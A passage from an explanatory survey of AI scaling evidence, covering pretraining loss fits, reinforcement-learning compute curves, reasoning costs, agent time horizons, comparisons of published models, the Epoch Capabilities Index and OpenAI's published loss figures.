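The largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed compute budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/200 of Chinchilla's. At that budget, the original constants and the refit, which come from the same experiments, differ by less than 0.02 in predicted loss. The gap grows to 0.056 at Chinchilla's budget and to 0.083 at a hundred times Chinchilla's budget, where it exceeds all the reducible loss that the refit predicts will remain. *Skaling* (2026) reports comparisons in which the Chinchilla formula's error is three to four times as large far outside the fitted range as within it.

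Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none at intermediate scales. They also noticed a slight bend in their results, so the trend among the smallest models differed from the trend among the largest.

Predictions of a plateau are just as vulnerable to error. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their scaling laws would contradict each other at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. The contradiction arose because their recipe added data so slowly that the predicted loss eventually fell below the lowest loss their laws allowed for that amount of data. Chinchilla used about two thirds of that compute. Adding data as quickly as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend would postpone the contradiction.

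A fitted curve also describes only one way of training. Hestness and colleagues found no method that improved the exponent, but they tried only a limited range, so their results don't rule out a better one. Gains from new methods may also change with scale. When Porian and colleagues tuned their training settings, the loss fell substantially for small models but only marginally for larger ones. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, however, helped at every scale they tried.

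The loss also doesn't measure usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which inventions produced it. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of 57 MMLU subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the "compute-optimal" ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and that some developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. Under Besiroglu's constants, a model half the size of the compute-optimal one for Chinchilla's training budget could reach the same loss with about 2.5 times the tokens. Training it would take roughly 26% more compute, but processing each token afterward would take about half as much.

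## Controlled experiments on later training, longer reasoning and task success

Developers pretrain models to lower their loss, then use reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to get more right answers, measured as success rates. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off as compute increases. Experiments can show how soon that happens and how much compute each gain takes before then.

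### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on studying how the results depend on compute. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics chip.) Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 problems, which it went through repeatedly. Every 100 training steps, the model tried 1,000 held-back problems 16 times each. The share of correct attempts is its pass rate, R, to which they fitted an S-shaped curve:

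$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its first half predicted the second half well and had a ceiling of 0.645. On that curve, going from 12,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours yields about 25% of the total possible gain, the next doubling 13%, and the one after that only 5%. This plateau is a stronger result than anything in the main pretraining experiments.

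Near its ceiling, the curve behaves like a power law with exponent B, here 1.7, so each doubling of compute removes roughly two thirds of the remaining gap. In pretraining, by contrast, halving the reducible loss took about 49 times the compute, even on the more favourable set of Chinchilla constants. But even at the ceiling, more than a third of attempts still fail.

The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the formula used. When Khatri and colleagues fitted an ordinary power law to the first half of the same run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 if they left out more of the early points. The S-curve predicted 0.645 in both cases, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

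Some changes raised the ceiling:

| Run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer solutions (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer solutions and larger batches slowed progress at first, so a developer judging by a short run would have rejected them. The larger model passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the compute. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Most single changes to the finished recipe affected only how fast the model approached the ceiling. The margin of error on a ceiling, estimated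 from repeated runs, was about 0.02.

Gains from reinforcement learning may level off partly because the model learns from the contrast between good and bad solutions to the same problem. It learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, and more of a fixed set of problems could fall into these two groups as training goes on. Khatri and colleagues measured each ceiling for one model and one set of training problems, so their results don't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general.

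### Straight lines and S-curves

Three follow-ups from 2026 mostly found a steady gain for each tenfold increase in compute. This is consistent with the S-curve, whose middle part is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a straight line or an S-curve better predicts the results of further training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then nearly doubled the compute to check the predictions. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code began to level off as the S-curve predicted.

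Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports straight-line gains for a large commercial model, both on training problems and on a held-out test. Meta measures the input in training steps rather than operations, so readers can't tell from the post how far the run was from a ceiling in compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because small models can play it and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, covering 36 combinations of the two stages. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a fixed amount to the puzzle score, and this amount was larger for models with more pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

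Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore complement each other. When the total budget was small, spending nearly all of it on pretraining worked best. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A developer who finds that reinforcement learning has become expensive may get more out of it by first improving the model it starts from.

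### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI charted the scores of o1, its first such model, on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Ord (*How Well Does RL Scale?*, 2025) reads the chart as showing that 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Ord finds similar slopes for several other models and tests, though some level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

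Accuracy rises by about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in cost. If an answer at 20% accuracy costs one cent, one at 50% costs 10 cents and one at 80% costs a dollar. The second 30-point gain therefore adds 90 cents per answer, ten times as much as the first.

Repeated attempts give the simplest example of why this might happen. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10 tries, once in 100 and once in 1,000, and that a checker recognises right answers. With ten tries, the model solves about two thirds of the first group. With a hundred, it solves nearly all of the first group and about two thirds of the second. Each tenfold increase in tries adds roughly one more group's worth of solved problems, until none are left to solve. Cheng and colleagues prove a related result, that success within N tries depends mainly on the problems that a model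 solves about once in N tries.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and describes accuracy rising in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then flattening, earlier on easy tests than on hard ones. But each point on its chart is a different model, so the trend reflects both longer reasoning and differences between models.

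*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) isolates the effect of reasoning length by giving two 32-billion-parameter models budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so a small drop could be due to chance, and the evidence that accuracy levels off is stronger than the evidence that it declines.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

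Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful, so its benefits bring an added cost each time the model is used. In one comparison, reinforcement learning improved a model somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but most of the gain came from letting it reason for about 30 times as long.

On OpenAI's charts, scores also rise more slowly with reinforcement learning compute than with inference compute. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope for inference. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A later chart that includes o1's successor, o3, fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

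Developers could make such increases because reinforcement learning used very little compute at first. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or 9%. Once reinforcement learning also uses 1 unit, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that gains from reinforcement learning for little extra compute were nearly over and that developers would have to rely on longer reasoning. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord gave a milder forecast for 2026, of a slight slowdown with about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning still possible.

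Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Denain agrees that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer outputs productive, and that the first users of a new ability may pay a lot. But Denain estimates that the price of a given ability then falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

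Denain also distrusts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, which have few data points, and methods have probably improved since. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe's slope was more than twice that of an older standard recipe. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases required, so 10,000 becomes 100.

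Evidence from 2026 supports Denain on this second point. If the slope depends on pretraining, as it did in chess, no single exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference can hold for all models. Meta's results also weaken the link between reinforcement learning and ever longer reasoning. Meta penalised long reasoning during training, and on some tests, including AIME, the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens before its solutions grew longer again.

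The argument about falling prices is less decisive because it mostly concerns the cost of reproducing an ability, while Ord is writing about the cost of advancing the frontier. Better chips and more efficient software also make the newest model cheaper to run, but distillation, which Denain lists among the causes of falling prices, needs a stronger model to copy. Denain adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured price declines may be overstated.

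### Small gains over many steps

Sinha and colleagues calculated that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that a model can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138. The calculation rests on two assumptions: the chance p of getting a step right is the same at every step, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p to the power t. Setting that equal to a target success rate s gives the longest task the model can manage:

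$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When the chance of error per step is small, the task length that gives a success rate of one half is about 0.693 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise that length to about 693 steps.

This makes small gains more valuable, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to achieve them. Suppose the error rate per step fell with compute as the reducible loss did in the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.1. Halving the error rate, and so doubling the task length, would take 1,024 times the compute. Ten times the compute would lengthen the task by only 26%. Sinha and colleagues show that task length can double at regular time intervals while gains in step accuracy shrink, but this doesn't establish how much compute each doubling requires.

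They also tested actual models on a long task. Each model received a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, kept a correct total in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far.

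Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models did worse after seeing their own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100.

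The assumption of constant accuracy therefore failed for ordinary models but held up better for reasoning models. The experiment used an artificial task. It also didn't test whether a single mistake ruins a task, because its scoring gives no credit to a model that corrects its mistakes, as a programmer would.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

The organisation METR tests AI agents on realistic software tasks and records how long people need to complete them. A model's "50% horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents have a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one day would complete two-day tasks a quarter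 of the time.

A constant failure rate fits the data only approximately. It implies that the horizon for 80% success should be about 3.1 times shorter than the one for 50%, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study, found it four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a formula in which the failure rate can change during a task, and Ord then accepted that the rate probably declines.

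*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a failure rate that declines over time across many tasks doesn't establish that the risk declines within any one of them. If half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per minute and the other half 20%, the average risk in the first minute is 11%. After half an hour, the agent has failed at nearly all the riskier tasks, so the average risk among those still running is about 2%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed.

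Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish between the explanations. Zhao notes that METR's repeated runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks of similar length must therefore differ a lot in difficulty. After allowing for this, Zhao finds signs that the failure rate *rises* during a task for five frontier models in METR's earlier data release. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times. The calculation also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and the rate could appear to rise only because human working time is a poor guide to difficulty.

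How much a lower failure rate lengthens the tasks that can be completed depends on whether the rate rises or falls during a task. If the total risk over a task grows as its length to the power k, then k is 1 for a constant failure rate, below 1 for a falling rate and above 1 for a rising one. Halving the risk at every point multiplies the task length achievable at a given success rate by 2 to the power 1/k. That is a factor of 2 if k is 1, 2.7 if k is 0.7, and 1.6 if k is 1.5.

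### Persuasion, translation and repeated attempts

Better models have little room to improve some outcomes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages about American political issues and measured how much the messages changed the views of 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and once a model reliably does both, a larger one can't do them much better.

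Scaling increases persuasion somewhat more in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds only 1.59 percentage points of persuasion, and a hundredfold increase adds 3.19. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their later training were 3.50 points apart, so a developer would gain more persuasion by changing a model's later training than by scaling it up a hundredfold.

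Professional translation benefits more clearly from additional training compute. In Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 translators completed 1,800 tasks with help from one of 13 language models or with no help. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as higher-skilled ones. Merali compared existing models, which also differ in data and methods, so some of the gain may come from those differences rather than from compute.

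The measured benefit of reinforcement learning can depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. In the chess experiments, more reinforcement learning kept raising the share of puzzles that a model solved on a single attempt. For the larger models, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell. On mathematics, Cheng and colleagues often found that models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task that their model could rarely do, the single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the many-attempt score from 34% to 51%. Further spending on reinforcement learning may therefore still be worthwhile for someone who needs one dependable answer, even when someone who can check many attempts would benefit more from spending on pretraining.

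## Comparisons of published models

Comparisons of published models cover the scale of the best commercial models, which controlled experiments rarely reach. However, they make it hard to tell whether a gain came from compute, methods or data.

### A survey of more than a thousand papers

Thompson and colleagues, whose fourth-power bound is described above, made one of the largest early comparisons. For the 2020 version of their paper, they examined 1,058 papers on five tasks: image classification, object detection, question answering, translation, and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text). Few of these papers reported their compute in full, so Thompson's team used two measures: the number of operations in a single pass through the network, and "hardware burden", which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training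 time.

The study had the most data on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It defines performance as one divided by the error rate, the share of photographs that a model labels wrongly. Compute per pass grew as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13.9. Halving the error therefore takes about 512 times the compute, with a range of 128 to about 15,000 times across the interval. Compute explained 43% of the variance in performance, and adding the year explained another 12%. Three years of better methods improved performance about as much as ten times the compute.

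The computation for a single pass doesn't reflect how many passes training took, so the ninth power describes the size of the network better than the computation used to train it. Hardware burden is closer to training computation, and it gave a power of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for the other three tasks.

The very high powers are unreliable. In the 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues extended the search to 1,527 papers, and the power for object detection dropped from around 50 to 16. Their estimate for named-entity recognition was 37, but it came from only 12 models and had an interval of 20 to 200. The ImageNet estimate was more reliable because it came from 80 models. This time the researchers counted all the operations in training and found a power of about 12, with compute explaining 71% of the variance.

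### What the trend would cost

Both versions extrapolate the ImageNet trend to lower error rates. The dollar figures are rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best error rate at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Estimated cost of reaching it | $1 million | $1 million |
| Projected cost of 5% error | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Projected cost of 1% error | $10²⁰ | $10¹⁶ |

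The projected cost of reaching 5% error fell a hundredfold in two years, partly because the record error rate had improved and partly because the estimated power relating compute to error had dropped. The projections seem to use the powers estimated from hardware burden. Cutting error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 100,000 times the compute at the 14th power, which matches the factor in the 2020 version, but would take only about 1,800 times at the ninth power.

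The choice of formula affects the projections even more. Thompson and colleagues also tried a formula in which compute grows exponentially with performance. It fitted past results about as well as the power law did, but its 2020 estimate of the cost of reaching 5% error was $10¹⁹, a hundred million times the power law's estimate. The data were not enough to determine which formula was right. Thompson and colleagues offered the projections as a measure of how much more efficient deep learning would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend such sums.

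In a 2021 article, the same group extrapolated from recent gains and projected an ImageNet error of 5% by 2025. The record-low error had fallen by about 12% a year between the two versions of the survey. From 9% in 2022, it would have had to fall by about 18% a year to reach 5% by 2025, so progress was already behind the projection.

### Gwern's criticism and the reply

In July 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen criticised the first version for relying on scattered results from the literature and ignoring controlled experiments on scaling, such as those already published by Hestness and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues. The criticism was fair, since a trend across papers mixes the effect of compute with everything else that changed.

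In a new section of the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues reply that an experiment on one family of models cannot capture innovation across the field. They also argue that researchers who shrink a good model to see how much worse it gets can mistake fragility for good scaling. For example, a model that becomes useless when trained with one fewer operation would appear to scale extremely well, even though there would be no reason to expect a larger version to be better.

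The main example is NASNet, a family of image classifiers whose compute grew as performance to the power of only 5.3. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest image models would have had an error of 6.85%, more than two points below the record, but no such model had appeared. For EfficientNet, a family that stayed near the record at most sizes, the exponent was 12.3, almost the same as the 12.2 for the field as a whole on the measure used for this comparison.

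The reply is more convincing against studies of image classifiers than against the later language-model experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues did not shrink a finished model, and they tested their result at a much larger scale by training Chinchilla.

When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their 2022 regression, the power relating compute to ImageNet error rose from 12.1 to 15.5, which means that halving the error would take about 46,000 times the compute instead of about 4,400. The simpler regression had counted some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute, because newer models tend to have both. Adding the year doesn't fully separate the two, though, because finding better methods may itself take more compute, as Thompson and colleagues noted in the 2020 version of the paper.

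### Scores that cannot exceed 100%

Shukla's "scaling wall" also comes from comparing published models. In the fitted curve, scores at the top of MMLU-Pro rise by about 1 to 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The slope falls from about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point at 10²⁷.

Much of this decline comes from the choice of curve. Shukla anchored an S-curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and the curve approaches a limit near 95%. Its exponent of 0.34 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose formula applies it to parameters rather than compute. With the same constants, the exponent for compute is 0.155, which would make the gains shrink more slowly.

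Any test with a maximum score has this problem. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) deals with it by converting scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which has no upper limit. In their data, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro, which multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2. The table shows what this rate would mean for a test with 1,000 questions.

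| Compute (multiple of the start) | Right answers | Gain since the previous row | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | – | 500 |
| 10 | 688 | 188 | 312 |
| 100 | 829 | 141 | 171 |
| 1,000 | 915 | 86 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 959 | 44 | 41 |

A flattening score is weak evidence of a limit on progress. In this comparison, the gain in correct answers falls by three quarters, but the number of wrong answers halves in each of the last two steps, and the log-odds of a correct answer rise by the same amount at every step. Someone who needs a model to avoid mistakes would see no slowdown.

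The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. In their 2020 projections, Thompson and colleagues treated the shortfall from a perfect score in English-to-French translation as an error rate of 54.4%, and estimated that cutting it to 10% would cost $10³⁵. But the score, called BLEU, measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human reference, and two good human translators rarely choose the same words. No amount of compute would remove the part of the "error" that comes from such differences in wording. The 2022 version has no projection for translation.

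### Separating compute from skill

Mertens and colleagues used log-odds to divide progress among its possible causes. Neil Thompson, who led the earlier survey, is one of the three authors. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models because the data did not include inference compute. They then fitted this equation, where y is a model's score after a correction for guessing and C is its training compute:

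$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

The period term δ captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term ν captures what one company does better than others, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder ε is specific to each model. Dividing any of these terms by β_c converts it to an equivalent amount of compute. For example, the period effect between the first and last parts of the sample was 0.69. Dividing this by 0.79 gives 0.88 powers of ten, so improvements in shared methods had the same effect as using about 7.5 times the compute.

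At the frontier, compute mattered far more than anything else. The highest corrected score rose from 30.2% in the first period, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6% in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer's own skill | +0.3 |
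| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that progress could slow significantly if compute stops growing as fast.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance, the developer explained about 14%, and 47% was specific to the individual model. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

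Mertens and colleagues include good engineering, better data and the use of stronger teacher models in "developer's own skill". They estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. The study counts only the operations used to train the model itself, so if a company trains on another model's outputs, part of its advantage may come from compute that someone else paid for.

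The 80–90% figure is less certain than the general finding. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released later in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed amount, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this source, and compute was still the largest factor.

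A bigger problem is that the slope was lower for larger models. Among the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger half. If the lower slope applies at the frontier, the 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed about 1.7 of the 2.5 points gained. The period effect among the larger models was 0.80, which at that slope equals the effect of about 51 times the compute, instead of 7.5 times. Better methods would then account for almost a third of the gain.

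This drop in slope is some of the better evidence for diminishing returns in published models, because log-odds remove the artificial ceiling. But each half has only 61 models, and errors in the compute estimates, which are worst for large commercial models, would make the slope look flatter than it is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different approach to the ceiling with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. As strong models reach the top of an easy test, harder ones continue to separate them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that links a model m to its score on a benchmark b:

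$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Unlike scores, which stop at 100%, C_m has no upper limit. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Progress on this scale sped up. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. The best fit was a line with a bend in April 2024, where growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio between the two rates was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1, but it excludes 1, the ratio for a steady pace.

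Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the WeirdML coding benchmark. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

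Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. The result may also reflect limited data, because the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

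By September 2026, the faster pace had held for almost two years. Epoch AI put growth at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models, compared with 6 for the others. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the data, 162.5, in June 2026. No model released in the next two months beat it, although two came within 1.5 points. Two months without a new record is well within the normal variation around the trend.

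Reasoning models probably don't fully explain the acceleration. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the acceleration and just outside its 90% interval. Non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster by then. Their record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and then by 10 points in the next 11 months. This may be because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that the following year looks slow.

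The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, sped up at different times. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points between March 2023 and August 2024, then jumped by 7.6 points in September 2024 with its first reasoning models. Anthropic's best score had been rising by about 12 points a year before it jumped by 7.5 points in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model in the data. After these jumps, both companies' best scores rose by about 16 points a year. One would expect this pattern if a new method spread from one developer to another.

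The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* questions whether the acceleration is real. It compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumptions in the formula. People also choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind, which could distort both the ECI and METR's horizon in the same way.

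The two companies' jumps came at different times, which counts against a distortion that affected all new models at once. But both jumps crossed the range from 134 to 137, so the scale could still be stretched there. The ECI is therefore better evidence that progress did not stall than of how much it accelerated.

Faster progress per year does not show that returns to compute have stopped diminishing, since developers may also have been spending more. But training compute alone cannot explain the recent gains. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly three times as much, and GPT-5 scored 24 points higher. GPT-4.5, for which Mertens and colleagues assumed far more compute than either, scored 12 points below GPT-5. Better methods and longer reasoning must account for much of the difference, but measuring how much each contributed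 would require figures for reinforcement learning and inference compute that developers rarely publish.

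## Developers' own measurements of frontier models

Only the developer of a frontier model can measure how far pretraining lowered its loss, and until late 2026 the leading companies almost never published the figure. Outsiders had to judge from finished products and press leaks whether larger pretraining runs still brought worthwhile gains.

### The slowdown debate of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar results at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that pretraining in its current form would end, because there was only one internet to learn from. Gary Marcus, a cognitive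 scientist who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the reports as confirmation, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there was no wall.

The idea soon spread outside the industry. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned lawmakers that their rules assumed ever larger pretraining runs just as that approach "may be hitting a wall". Benchmark results gave the idea some support. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, no model since has led for a third as long.

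OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company described it as its largest model so far and charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems on AIME, a school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model released a month earlier. The comparison with o3-mini made it look as though a very expensive pretraining run had brought little benefit.

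That conclusion conflated two possibilities. If larger runs had stopped lowering the loss, the scaling laws had failed. If the loss was still falling as predicted but users noticed little difference, the scaling laws still held, and the disappointment was about how useful a lower loss is. Press accounts rarely made clear which of the two possibilities company insiders had observed.

### OpenAI's loss data

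On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published relevant figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data, so anyone who wants to follow the field should track how good the predictors are. Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on levels of loss that they will not go below until they can better understand and monitor their models. The post acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

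OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out sample of its own source code. The figures are for the base models, before any reinforcement learning. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models.

OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The table converts the losses into perplexities and into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token.

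| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.80 (recent models are lower) | 2.23 | 45% |

All these losses are far below Chinchilla's, which was a little under 2, at least partly because code is more predictable than prose. The small differences between models add up because they apply to every token. On a typical stretch of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.80 assigns the actual code about 60,000 times the probability that GPT-4 does.

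METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast.

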